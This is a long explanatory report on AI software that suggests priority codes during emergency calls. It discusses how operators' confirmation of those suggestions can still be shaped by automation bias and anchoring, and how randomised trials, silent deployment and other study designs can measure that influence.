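# Human Confirmation of AI Suggestions in Emergency Call Evaluation

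## What happens between an emergency call and a dispatch, and where does AI come in?

An emergency call centre answers calls to a number such as 911 in the United States or 112 in Europe, works out what has happened and sends help. Code for America's *Introduction to the Types of 911 Professionals and Their Roles* cites a 2022 estimate that American centres take 240 million calls a year. Some centres now run AI software that listens to calls alongside the operator who answers them. The software suggests how severe the emergency is, how fast help should go or where to route the caller, and the operator may accept or reject the suggestion. It remains unclear whether an operator who is free to reject a suggestion makes the same decision she would have made without seeing it.

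### One call, from pick-up to dispatch

Suppose a man calls because his father has chest pain. The call-taker first needs the address, because an ambulance can leave with only a vague description of the problem but not without a destination. The call-taker then asks whether the father is awake, whether he is breathing, and what the pain is like. By the end of the call, the case needs a priority code, which determines what kind of help is sent and how fast.

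In *Structured and Standardized Emergency Call Systems from an Automation Research Perspective*, Franke, Elsenbast and Mentler describe how large centres tend to divide the work between a call-taker and a dispatcher. The call-taker manages the caller, classifies the medical problem and decides on the code. The dispatcher then picks the crew, alerts it and follows the case. Software usually sends the code, priority and location to the dispatcher. This division lets the dispatcher alert an ambulance while the call-taker is still on the phone, though some of what the caller said may not reach the dispatcher. In many German centres, one person does both jobs.

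Dispatchers already work with suggestions. In the process Franke and colleagues describe, the system proposes a vehicle, often the nearest one, and the dispatcher accepts or rejects it.

These steps are subject to time targets. *New Call-Processing Standard Now Available*, a notice from the National Emergency Number Association (NENA) in the United States, says centres should answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds. That interval runs from the call's arrival until two-way communication can begin, according to the NENA wording reproduced in Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards*. NENA sets no fixed time for the questioning and coding that follow, but the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) does. CONFIRE's *911 Call-Processing Workshop*, a briefing by a Californian dispatch agency, lists the NFPA limits as 64 seconds in general and 90 seconds for calls that involve medical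 questioning or translation. For the most urgent events, FireRescue1, a trade site for fire crews, quotes an NFPA target of 60 seconds in 90% of cases, but objects that the figure is based on consensus without statistics to support it. The chest pain call would fall under the 90-second limit, which has to cover the address, the questions and the code.

Real calls often take longer. NFPA Journal (2023) reported on a study of call records in which processing took 1 minute 18 seconds on average in centres that followed the NFPA standard, and nearly 7 minutes in centres that followed no standard. Even in the first group, about a third of calls took a minute or more. NFPA Journal also noted that few centres seem able to meet the requirements, and that no scientific evidence shows these particular numbers to be vital. Answering can be slow too. City of Portland's *Emergency Call Answer Time* reports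 that the city answered 48% of 911 calls within 20 seconds in 2024. The standards are therefore goals, but they matter for AI because an operator who wants to check a suggestion has to do so within the same minute or two.

### The priority code before machine learning

Software proposed priority codes long before it could learn from data. Scripted questioning goes back to the Medical Priority Dispatch System of 1978. Franke and colleagues sort the systems now in use into two broad types. A structured system gives the call-taker a guideline for the conversation, but she may depart from it and picks the code herself. A standardised system shows her the exact wording of each question, accepts few answers other than yes, no, unknown and unclear, and follows a decision tree whose end points are the codes. One such system has 5,564 of them. In standardised systems, the software generates the code,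 although some versions let the call-taker raise the priority by hand.

The call-taker still uses her judgement in a standardised system, but one step earlier, when she turns the caller's words into one of the permitted answers. A caller may say "he's sort of awake, but he isn't making sense", which is neither a yes nor a no. Franke and colleagues count this against standardised systems because it weakens the comparability that the script is meant to provide.

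Finland runs a computer-assisted system of this sort nationwide, which Salminen, Kaartinen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers*. The operator goes through a series of mandatory and optional questions, and an analysis tool generates a code with a category, such as chest pain, and a priority from A to D. An ambulance responds with lights and siren for priorities A and B. A crew must reach the patient within 30 minutes for priority C and within two hours for priority D.

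Salminen and colleagues compared these codes with what ambulance crews found on arrival, for 6,416 dispatches around Tampere in August 2021. They classed each case as urgent or not using the crew's own assessment and set criteria, including the treatment the patient received and the priority of the drive to hospital. Over-triage, rating a call as more urgent than it is, occurred in 71% of the 2,341 dispatches with an A or B code. Under-triage, rating a call as less urgent than it is, occurred in 3% of the 4,075 dispatches with a C or D code. The 3% figure somewhat understates the problem, because 126 of the 814 urgent patients, about 15%, had received one of these two slower codes.

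The system was especially cautious with chest pain. It gave 516 of 631 calls an urgent code, but only 105 of those 516 cases met the criteria for urgency. The father in the example would therefore get an urgent response he did not need about two times in three. Salminen and colleagues accept some over-triage in exchange for a fast response to cardiac arrests and strokes, but too much of it ties up ambulances, wears out crews and raises the risk of crashes. Some over-triage came from the rules themselves. The category "unspecific symptoms" had no C or D option, so operators could do little within it to prevent over-triage, which occurred in 88% of its dispatches.

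None of these errors involved AI suggestions. Operators and rule-based software produced them together, and they are the sort of baseline that an AI suggestion would have to beat. They also show why influence and harm need to be treated separately. Influence is the difference between the decision an operator makes with the suggestion on her screen and the one she would have made without it. If a suggestion led her to send a man with a pulled muscle a C response instead of one with lights and siren, its influence would be large and beneficial.

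### Where AI can enter

*From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI" for systems that learn patterns from data and "automation" for systems that execute fixed procedures, though it acknowledges that some products combine the two. For the operator, part of the difference is whether a result can be traced. Anyone with the decision tree can follow the father's answers to the code for his call. A learned model's output may not be traceable in this way, and the paper warns that clinicians who cannot see why a system produced an output also struggle to tell when its assumptions are wrong.

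Franke and colleagues use a scale from automation research with four stages at which a machine can do part of the work: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Together, AI tools for emergency calls cover most of these stages.

Transcription and translation belong to the first stage. Nashville has used live transcription since June 2024, according to CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, and New Orleans uses AI for both tasks. *Improving 911 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, lists addresses, names and descriptions among the details such tools capture. A transcript can affect an operator's decision even though it contains no proposal and so is not a suggestion in the sense used here. For example, an operator who reads a transcript with a "not" missing may choose a different code.

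In Sumter County, Florida, which handles about 80,000 calls a year, a Motorola system transcribes and summarises every 911 call and can flag terms such as "cardiac arrest" or "shooting". The county's 911 coordinator says in Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance* that this allows responders to leave while the operator is still collecting information. By this account, a flag can lead to an earlier dispatch even though it carries no priority code.

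An alert for a suspected condition goes further because it interprets the call, for example by showing a message that the patient may be in cardiac arrest. The operator still formally sets the priority, but accepting the suspected condition can come close to settling it. In the Finnish data, 48 of the 51 dispatches in the cardiac arrest category had an urgent code. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that Seattle's fire department began using AI on live medical calls in 2023.

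At the third stage, the AI proposes the decision itself, either a priority or a route, such as a transfer to a non-emergency line. In an NTIA fact sheet, New Orleans's emergency communications district says the city introduced what the district calls "AI triage", starting with 911 calls about motor vehicle accidents.

Reordering the queue doesn't fit the scale well. The same NTIA fact sheet presents call diversion as a way to shorten waits and put critical calls first. If software does the sorting, it acts before any operator has picked up, so she has no suggestion to reject. A caller whom the software has moved down the queue waits longer, and the operator has the final say over his priority code only after that wait.

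### Forms of confirmation

Confirmation is the step where an operator accepts, changes or dismisses a suggestion before it takes effect. Confirmation screens differ considerably, and the clearest way to tell them apart is by what happens when the operator does nothing.

| Form of confirmation | What the operator sees | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissible pop-up | An alert on top of her usual screen | Her own code stands |
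| Pre-filled code | The suggested code, already in its field | The suggestion takes effect |
| Forced choice | A prompt to accept or reject before she can go on | The case does not move on |
| Comparison after entry | The suggestion, once she has entered her own code | Her own code stands |

When an operator leaves a pre-filled code unchanged, the record does not show whether they agreed with it or never looked at it. Standardised systems that let call-takers raise the generated priority but not lower it have a similar default, except that call-takers can correct only under-triage, not over-triage. A forced choice, like the one dispatchers face over vehicles, at least produces an answer to every suggestion, though clicking "accept" does not prove that the operator considered it.

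Two well-known tendencies, automation bias and anchoring, make the order of events important. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to a commission error, in which the operator acts on a wrong suggestion, or an omission error, in which she misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Pop-ups invite omission errors because an operator can take the absence of one to mean that nothing is wrong. Anchoring is the tendency to keep later judgements close to a first value or label. An operator who sees a "C" on the screen before the son mentions that his father is sweating and grey may give those signs less weight than one who hears about them first.

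Only the comparison after entry requires the operator to commit to a judgement before she sees the suggestion. It takes time, which is scarce during an emergency call. Hou and colleagues cite studies in which people relied more on the AI's suggestions when they had little time to observe the situation beforehand, and followed them less blindly when they had enough time to decide afterwards. A centre that adds the comparison but gives the operator only a few seconds to resolve a disagreement may lose part of the benefit.

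### How many centres use AI, and for what

The newest American figures date from December 2026. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, which found that 42% of 911 centres are "using, piloting or evaluating" AI. This figure combines centres that rely on AI every day with centres still evaluating it, so the share in regular use is probably lower. The respondents thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, non-emergency calls and translation.

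An earlier survey, the 2025 *Pulse of 9-1-1* report, breaks AI use down by task. It drew on 1,379 public safety professionals, according to Police1. NENA ran it with Carbyne, which sells call-handling technology, and the head of Carbyne wrote the summary in Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*, so the summary's enthusiasm should be treated with some caution. Among respondents who already had AI, one in four used it for live transcription and 19% for translation. Another 10% were piloting automated triage, virtual assistants or both. Since that 10% counts only adopters and includes virtual assistants, AI that proposes a severity or a route was a small part of the total in 2025. Demand was much higher than use, with 49% naming automated triage among the functions that would most lighten their workload, more than named transcription.

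Some AI tools in these centres are not directly involved in coding calls. According to CISA, supervisors in North Central Texas are testing a program that flags when a call-taker has handled several tragic calls in a row. Adoption figures are therefore a poor measure of how many priority codes AI has influenced.

The December 2026 respondents also broadly agreed that AI will never replace human public safety workers. But AI can still influence the code an operator chooses. No suggestion takes effect until she confirms it, and she may reject any of them, yet an operator with full authority to enter a B may still enter a C because a C was on the screen. Her authority over the code therefore does not show that she alone decides it, with the AI only supplying information, much as the caller does. Whether she alone decides matters in law too, because the EU's AI Act lists systems that classify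 emergency calls or set dispatch priorities as high-risk, as EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* (2024) explains.

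## What would it take to show that confirmation erased the AI's influence?

If the AI suggests a C for the father with chest pain and the operator enters a C, the dispatch record looks the same whether she had already settled on a C or was about to enter a B. Telling these cases apart would require comparing the code she entered with the one she would have entered without the suggestion, and nobody has a record of the second code.

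### Two decisions on one call

Statisticians handle such comparisons with potential outcomes, a notation that has symbols for what would have happened as well as for what did. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, use it for a judge who may or may not receive a computed risk score, and it carries over to emergency calls. For call i, write Zᵢ = 1 if the operator sees the suggestion and Zᵢ = 0 if the software hides it. Write Dᵢ(1) for the code she enters if she sees it and Dᵢ(0) for the code she enters if she does not. The suggestion influenced call i if

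Dᵢ(1) ≠ Dᵢ(0)

and confirmation erased the AI's influence if the two codes are equal on every call.

An operator either sees the AI's suggestion during a call or doesn't, so we can't observe both the code she would choose with it and the code she would choose without it. Playing her the recording later without the suggestion approximates the missing case, but she has already heard the call once. Evidence about influence therefore comes from comparing groups of calls with and without suggestions, and it is only as good as the reasons for thinking the groups are otherwise alike.

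"Without the suggestion" can mean two things. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, distinguish the decision a person makes when a running system sends no recommendation from the one she makes when there is no system. The distinction matters for pop-ups because their absence can reassure an operator. If it does, a trial that hides some alerts without telling her which calls it covers would compare alerts with false reassurance, not with unaided work.

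The decision also involves more than the priority code. McLaughlin and Spiess warn that a record with two options leaves out effort and timing. An operator might enter code B with or without the AI, but with it she might do so half a minute sooner or skip a question she would normally ask. A study that compares only codes would count that call as uninfluenced.

### A hundred urgent calls

Three claims are easy to confuse: that the suggestions changed no decisions, that they changed decisions but not overall accuracy, and that they made decisions worse. To see how these differ, suppose that 100 calls all turn out to be urgent. The AI wrongly rates 20 of them as low priority and rates the other 80 correctly.

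| | AI wrong (20 calls) | AI right (80 calls) | All 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triaged, suggestion hidden | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Under-triaged, suggestion shown | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Operator agrees with AI, suggestion hidden | 10 | 72 | 82 |
| Operator agrees with AI, suggestion shown | 14 | 77 | 91 |

The AI's suggestions changed nine of the operators' decisions. On the 20 calls where the AI was wrong, four more patients got a slow response, and on the other 80 calls, five fewer did. Because these changes nearly cancel out, total under-triage only falls from 18 to 17, and a manager who looked only at the totals might conclude that the operators had made up their own minds.

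That count assumes that no one moves against the suggestion. McLaughlin and Spiess sort responses into four types. A person can ignore the recommendation, comply with it, defy it by doing the opposite, or change, abandoning her own choice whenever any recommendation appears. Their monotonicity assumption rules out the last two, so a suggestion can move a decision only towards itself. This is plausible for most operators, but one who has come to distrust the AI might upgrade a call because the AI rated it low. If some operators did that, further changes in opposite directions could cancel out within each column. The smallest number of changed decisions that fits the table is nine, and the largest is 27.

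So the AI did change decisions here, though accuracy stayed roughly the same. It did no net harm, but it did harm four patients. A small difference could have reversed the overall result. If the suggestions had prevented only three of the eight errors in the second column, under-triage would have risen to 19. The AI would then have done net harm while changing only seven decisions, fewer than before.

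Counting errors also treats them as equally serious, but one missed cardiac arrest can outweigh several slow responses to milder emergencies. Once the sample includes non-urgent calls, over-triage has to be weighed too. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) makes the weighting explicit by setting the weight of a missed case at one and letting the analyst choose the weight of a false alarm. That choice can affect whether the AI is judged to have improved decisions, but not whether it influenced them.

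### Why agreement and override rates don't measure influence

A centre's software can easily log how often operators accept suggestions. In the example it would log 91% agreement and nine overrides: six of the wrong suggestions and three of the correct ones. (That there are also nine changed decisions is a coincidence.)

A second centre could have operators who under-triage the same 14 and three calls even when they work alone. Its log would also show 91% agreement and nine overrides, even though the AI had changed nothing. The log alone therefore can't show whether the AI had any influence. A high agreement rate may only mean that the AI and the operators both triage well, or that they make the same mistakes.

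The operator's ability to refuse mattered for the six patients whose wrong suggestions were overridden, but those overrides don't prove that the final say removed the AI's influence. If seeing a suggestion never leads operators to reject a code they would otherwise have chosen, all six overrides come from the ten calls that they would have coded correctly by themselves. The overrides then preserved six of those ten correct decisions and added none, so the same 20 calls can contain both overrides and influence.

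Acceptances mislead in a similar way. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a traditional view that counts accepting an incorrect recommendation as over-reliance. By that standard, the operators over-relied on the AI 14 times, but they would have made ten of those errors without it.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by defining reliance only for cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's. The reliance level is the probability that the person goes with the AI in those cases. In the example, the operators' own answers would have differed from the AI's on 18 calls, ten where the AI was wrong and eight where it was right. They switched to the AI's answer on nine of these, so the AI influenced only 9% of all calls, but the reliance level is 50%.

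Guo and colleagues also separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. In the example, the operators chose poorly. If they had tossed a coin on each of the 18 disagreements, they would have averaged five harmful switches and four helpful ones, for a total of 19 under-triaged calls. Using their own judgement, they made four harmful switches and five helpful ones. The suggestions mostly moved errors from one group of patients to another.

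### The same pattern in a courtroom

Something similar happened in a field experiment with a real judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. At an arrested person's first hearing, the judge decides whether to require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court. Imai and colleagues arranged for the judge to receive a risk assessment, with a recommendation, only when the case number was even. The judge could accept, modify or ignore it. Since clerks assigned the numbers in sequence, the two groups of cases differed only by chance.

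In the first 1,891 cases, the judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when shown it, with a standard error of 2.0. Ben-Michael and colleagues could measure this because they had the recommendation for every case, including those where the judge never saw it. Comparing only the number of signature bonds would have missed the difference, because the judge accepted one in 705 cases with the assessment and in 705 without it, about three quarters of each group.

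Both results can hold because the recommendations made some decisions harsher and others more lenient, and the two shifts cancelled out in the total. In the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues give, where the assessment recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52% after seeing it. Where it recommended a signature bond, the judge's use of them rose from 85% to 89%. If seeing a recommendation never moved the judge away from it, the recommendations changed roughly one decision in 18.

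Accuracy did not measurably change. It was harder to measure, because nobody can observe what a person held to cash bail would have done if released on a signature. Ben-Michael and colleagues got round this by using the random assignment, which means both groups should contain the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble. If one group has more correct releases, it must therefore have fewer needless bail decisions by the same margin. This let them calculate the difference between the groups' error rates without knowing either rate. Dispatch has a milder form of the problem. Crews examine the patients they reach, but if an operator routes a caller to an advice line, no one may find out how ill he was. Influence is therefore easier to measure than harm, because it can be calculated from the codes and suggestions alone, without knowing the patient's true condition.

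The Dane County results come from interim data on a single judge, who had a police affidavit to read and sometimes heard from lawyers on both sides. They show that a recommendation can change individual decisions without changing the totals, but the size of the effect is a poor guide to how a recommendation would influence an operator with 90 seconds. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in judicial decisions, finds at most modest effects on bail and sentencing so far, and large gaps in knowledge of how judges respond to advice.

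### Weight of advice

When a judgement is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moved as well as whether she moved. They ask for an initial estimate, show the advice and ask for a final one:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose an operator puts the chance of cardiac arrest at 40%, the AI puts it at 80%, and she settles on 60%. The weight she gave the AI's advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of about 0.3 in research on advice generally, and 0.54 for family doctors who estimated cancer risk with AI.

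The formula is undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero, so it excludes cases where the two already agree. When the gap between them is small, the formula can produce extreme scores. For example, an operator who starts at 78%, sees advice of 80% and ends at 70% scores −4. Researchers often force such scores into the range from zero to one, which Rosbach and colleagues warn can hide the true extent of the advice's influence. An alternative formula always stays within that range, but it uses absolute distances, so it loses the direction of the change.

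Priority codes pose a more basic difficulty because they are ordered labels, not quantities, so the step from A to B may not equal the step from C to D. For such answers, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the switch fraction, the share of cases in which people abandon their initial answer for the AI's. In the 100-call example, nine of the 18 disagreements end in a switch.

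On a live call, the caller keeps talking between the operator's first and final estimates, a complication that a laboratory can avoid. If the son mentions that his father has gone grey and the operator raises her estimate from 40% to 80%, the formula counts the whole change as the AI's influence. The formula also needs an answer she gave before seeing the advice. A centre that shows the suggestion after she enters her own code has that answer. Where the code is pre-filled, there is no initial answer, and asking her for one would change the process under study.

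### Randomised display

The most direct way to measure influence is to randomize whether the operator sees the suggestion, as in Dane County and in a Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest alerts. When the suggestion is hidden, the software must still run and record what it would have suggested. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call this silent deployment. Without those records, evaluators could compare average priorities but not agreement with the suggestion, so they could miss increases and decreases that cancel out.

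If the display varies from call to call, each operator handles both kinds of call, so differences between strict and lenient operators largely cancel out. But operators also carry their experience from one call to the next. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that a judge who sees a score on only half the cases may ignore it to stay consistent, or may learn its patterns and apply them to the other half. They model three ways the experiment itself can affect a judge's responsiveness to the score: it rises with the share of cases that carry a score, falls as high-risk flags use up the judge's capacity to act on them, and falls as the judge sees the tool make mistakes. Imai and colleagues tested their data for such carry-over and found none, but acknowledge that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

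Wang and Baiocchi work out how large the error can be. In one of their models, each exposure makes a person more inclined to agree with the AI. Let p be the share of calls with the suggestion shown, a the AI's accuracy, and b the amount that constant exposure would eventually add to the probability of agreement. In a long trial that randomises call by call, the estimated effect on accuracy falls short of the effect under full use by

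(1 − p) × (2a − 1) × b.

If the suggestion is shown on half the calls, the AI is right 80% of the time and b = 0.2, the shortfall is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or six percentage points. For agreement itself, the model implies a shortfall of ten points. A centre that ran such a trial, found little influence and switched the AI on for every call could end up with considerably more influence than it had measured. In this model, the growing deference raises accuracy because the AI is right more often than not.

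Carry-over also makes D(0) ambiguous. An operator who has never worked with the AI may code a call differently from one who has used it for a year and has it switched off today. Wang and Baiocchi call this difference the skilling effect, which is negative if people get worse at working alone. To measure it, they propose a trial that assigns some operators to see suggestions throughout and some never to see them. The rest are assigned to start or stop seeing them on staggered dates.

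Their design removes the bias but requires many participants. In their simulations of growing deference, it estimated the average effect on accuracy better than call-by-call randomisation only with at least about 175 decision-makers when carry-over was strong (b = 0.2), and about 3,700 when it was weak (b = 0.05). Few single centres employ that many operators. A small centre may do better to randomise by call and state that its estimate describes exposure to the AI on only some calls. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use.

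### Silent mode and before-and-after comparisons

In silent mode, the AI runs on live calls but operators do not see its output. This records the operators' unaided codes and the AI's suggestions without exposing patients to wrong suggestions. It cannot measure influence, because no one makes a decision with the suggestion on screen, but it can show the maximum number of decisions the AI could change. In the 100-call example, that maximum is the 18 calls on which the operators and the AI disagree, assuming that seeing a suggestion never pushes an operator away from it. If a silent run found almost no disagreements, the AI could have little influence on codes, but it would also offer little benefit.

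Comparing a silent period with the live period that follows it mixes the AI's effects with those of everything else that changed between the two. Wang and Baiocchi list growing experience, shifts in the population and scarcer resources as sources of change over time. In dispatch, a flu season, a revised protocol or a shortage of ambulances could each change the mix of codes within weeks. Many centres will still be drawn to this comparison because it is easy to run and describes full use. The rise in referrals in Seattle after its fire department introduced AI prompts is evidence of this before-and-after kind.

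A silent period lets the centre compare how often operators agreed with the AI before and after its suggestions became visible, as well as the mix of codes. A flu season may bring in more urgent calls, but there is no obvious reason it would also raise agreement. It still might, if flu calls happen to be easy for both the AI and the operators to code. Centres that share a service could reduce this problem further by making suggestions visible on different dates, because those still in silent mode would show how agreement changes while suggestions stay hidden.

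### Blind re-rating of recorded calls

Recordings allow researchers to have the same call evaluated with and without AI suggestions. Rosbach and colleagues made a similar comparison with tissue images. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, waited two weeks so that memories would fade, and then had them rate the images again with AI predictions. The AI improved performance overall, but it also led experts to replace a correct first assessment with a wrong one at a rate of about 7%. The AI's prediction had nearly as much weight in the final estimates as the expert's own first estimate.

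This design comes closer than any other to observing both D(1) and D(0). But people don't rate the same material identically twice, even without AI, so some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency that happened to match the AI's suggestions. Every expert also worked alone first and then with the AI, so practice could account for part of the improvement. A dispatch study could address both problems by varying the order and by having some operators rate the recordings twice without any suggestion, to measure how often their ratings change.

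Someone listening to a recording can't ask the son whether his father is sweating, and no ambulance depends on her answer. If the AI's main effect is to change which questions the operator asks, a re-rating study will miss it, because the original operator has already chosen the questions.

Experienced reviewers can also use the recordings to rate how urgent each call really was. They should do this without knowing what the AI suggested or what the operator entered. If they see the suggestion, it may sway their ratings too and make the AI look more accurate than it is. A randomised trial shows which decisions changed, and it should be paired with these ratings to judge whether the changes were improvements.

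### How small an effect a trial would have to rule out

A study can find no significant difference even when one exists. The Dane County estimate had a margin of error of about four percentage points. Even if the measured change in agreement had been exactly zero, the data would still have been compatible with recommendations that altered four decisions in every 100. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 15 times as many cases, or some 29,000.

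That is a large number for a courthouse but not for an emergency line. Sumter County receives 80,000 calls a year, so it would reach that number in under five months if the AI made a suggestion on every call. The trial would have to test agreement with each type of suggestion separately, rather than the overall mix of priority codes. In Dane County that mix hardly changed, so a test based on it would have missed the AI's influence.

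## Why do people follow a suggestion they are free to reject?

People often follow a suggestion because it is sensible to do so. Suppose an operator leans towards a B, the AI suggests a C, and the AI has usually been right in disagreements like this one. She will make fewer errors if she switches in such cases. It is harder to explain why people also switch when their own answer was right and they had the information to know it. Research on this began in aircraft cockpits and later moved into medicine. None of the experiments described here took place on an emergency line, where the operator has to judge by what she hears, decide within seconds and look after a frightened caller.

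### The cockpit experiments and what followed

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. Their 80 volunteers were students, according to Aviation Today's *Blindly following the computer* (2000), and half flew with the computer's help. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The students who had only their instruments performed better and had much higher response rates than those who also had the computer.

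The aided students could have done equally well by reading the same instruments, but they seem to have relied on the aid instead. An operator might likewise overlook a caller's description of gasping because no cardiac arrest alert had appeared (an omission error), or accept a C for a patient whose symptoms warranted a B (a commission error).

Mosier, Skitka and Heers put professional pilots through flight scenarios with similar opportunities for error. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who reported feeling accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, perhaps because careful people are more inclined to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. An operator who later explains why she confirmed a code may likewise sincerely recall a symptom the caller never mentioned.

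Rosbach and colleagues report that in studies Goddard and colleagues reviewed in 2012, clinicians abandoned a right answer to follow wrong advice at rates of 6% to 11%. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26% in relative terms, so someone who would get 20 of 100 such cases wrong alone would get about 25 wrong with the advice. Researchers had mostly linked automation bias to multitasking, but Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review also found it in people with a single task, possibly because the output is hard to check. An operator does several things at once, and the output is hard for her to check because she cannot see the patient.

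Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explained much of this through attention. When several tasks compete for attention, people stop watching the one that the machine seems to be handling. They called this complacency and treated it as overlapping with automation bias. They found both in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. On this account, an operator who knows that the AI makes mistakes can still miss one because her attention is on the caller.

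### What a suggestion changes during a call

The simplest mechanism is anchoring, in which the operator adjusts away from the code on the screen as the caller talks, but not far enough. In a pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues on estimating tumour-cell percentages, a fitted model gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's prediction. For a given first estimate, a prediction 10 points higher went with a final answer 4.4 points higher. The AI's influence was weaker, but still present, when its prediction was further from the truth than the expert's first estimate.

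People can move a percentage estimate part of the way towards the advice, but they must either keep or change a priority code. A moderate pull towards the advice will therefore leave most codes unchanged and change those that were close calls. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, note that people often rely more on AI when a case is neither clearly mild nor severe and the signs conflict. Anchoring should therefore have little effect for a patient who has stopped breathing, but a considerable effect for the father with chest pain.

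A suggestion can also change what the operator asks. If the screen shows a C, she may skip the question about sweating, or ask "He's breathing normally, is he?", which invites a yes. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' argument that automated cues make people less likely to look for other diagnostic information. Looking for more information doesn't always help. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found that lay people grew more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

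Experiments with images cannot capture this effect fully. A pathologist can see the whole image whatever the AI predicts, but an operator learns much of what she knows about a call only by asking. The AI's influence on calls could therefore be larger than the image studies suggest. Scripts limit this influence to some extent, because an operator who must ask a fixed series of questions can't skip one when the AI's suggestion seems to make it unnecessary.

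The suggestion may also lower the amount of evidence an operator needs. If she would normally want two or three warning signs before entering an A, she might settle for one when the screen already shows an A. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect. In the experiment, 46 dermatology physicians first answered questions alone. They then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answer. In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did.

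Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supporting sources at random, so the questions with persuasive sources may also have been the harder ones. But the difference is large, and callers often say things that seem to support a suggestion. "He's not quite himself" fits a stroke, low blood sugar or a bad night's sleep. An operator who hears it just after the AI has suggested one of these may take it as confirmation. Showing her an explanation of the suggestion may not prevent this. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

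An operator can sometimes reasonably ask for less evidence when an accurate AI has made a suggestion, because the suggestion is evidence too. But the suggestion loses much of its value when the AI and the operator are relying on the same words. If the caller says his father has "pulled something", both may conclude that the problem is muscular. The operator may then feel that two sources agree, even though both conclusions rest on the same phrase.

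### Reliable software and rare errors

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has been generally reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending. The last two conditions are familiar to emergency operators. Because of the first, improving the AI can make operators worse at noticing the errors that remain.

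A made-up example shows how little an operator may learn from experience. Suppose 1 call in 125 is a cardiac arrest, which is roughly that category's share of the Finnish dispatches. The software flags 90% of arrests and wrongly flags 2% of other calls. Over 12,500 calls, it produces these results:

| | Arrest | No arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 248 | 338 |
| No alert | 10 | 12,152 | 12,162 |

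An operator who assumes there is no arrest whenever the AI gives no alert is wrong in about one of every 1,200 calls without an alert. If she handles 40 calls a shift, she can expect to miss an arrest around once every 30 shifts, and she may not find out unless the ambulance crew reports back. She learns from her other calls that she doesn't need to listen for arrests herself, because each extra check takes seconds and almost never finds anything.

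She could also miss the arrest even if she doesn't trust the software, because she has stopped expecting one. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because errors of omission with alerting systems have several causes. The usual responses, training and changes in procedure, don't address all of them. Telling this operator to be more sceptical of the AI would do little good if the problem is what she expects to hear.

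### Blame for overriding and blame for agreeing

An operator may also follow a suggestion to protect herself. Let q be the probability, in her own judgement, that the AI is right. If she overrides a correct suggestion she faces blame Bₒ, and if she agrees with a wrong one she faces blame Bₐ. An operator who cared only about blame would agree whenever

q > Bₐ / (Bₐ + Bₒ).

If confirming a wrong suggestion and overriding a right one bring equal blame, the person evaluating the call confirms when she thinks the AI is more likely right than wrong. If overriding a right suggestion brings four times as much blame, her threshold falls from 50% to 20%, so she would confirm a suggestion that she believed had only a 25% chance of being right.

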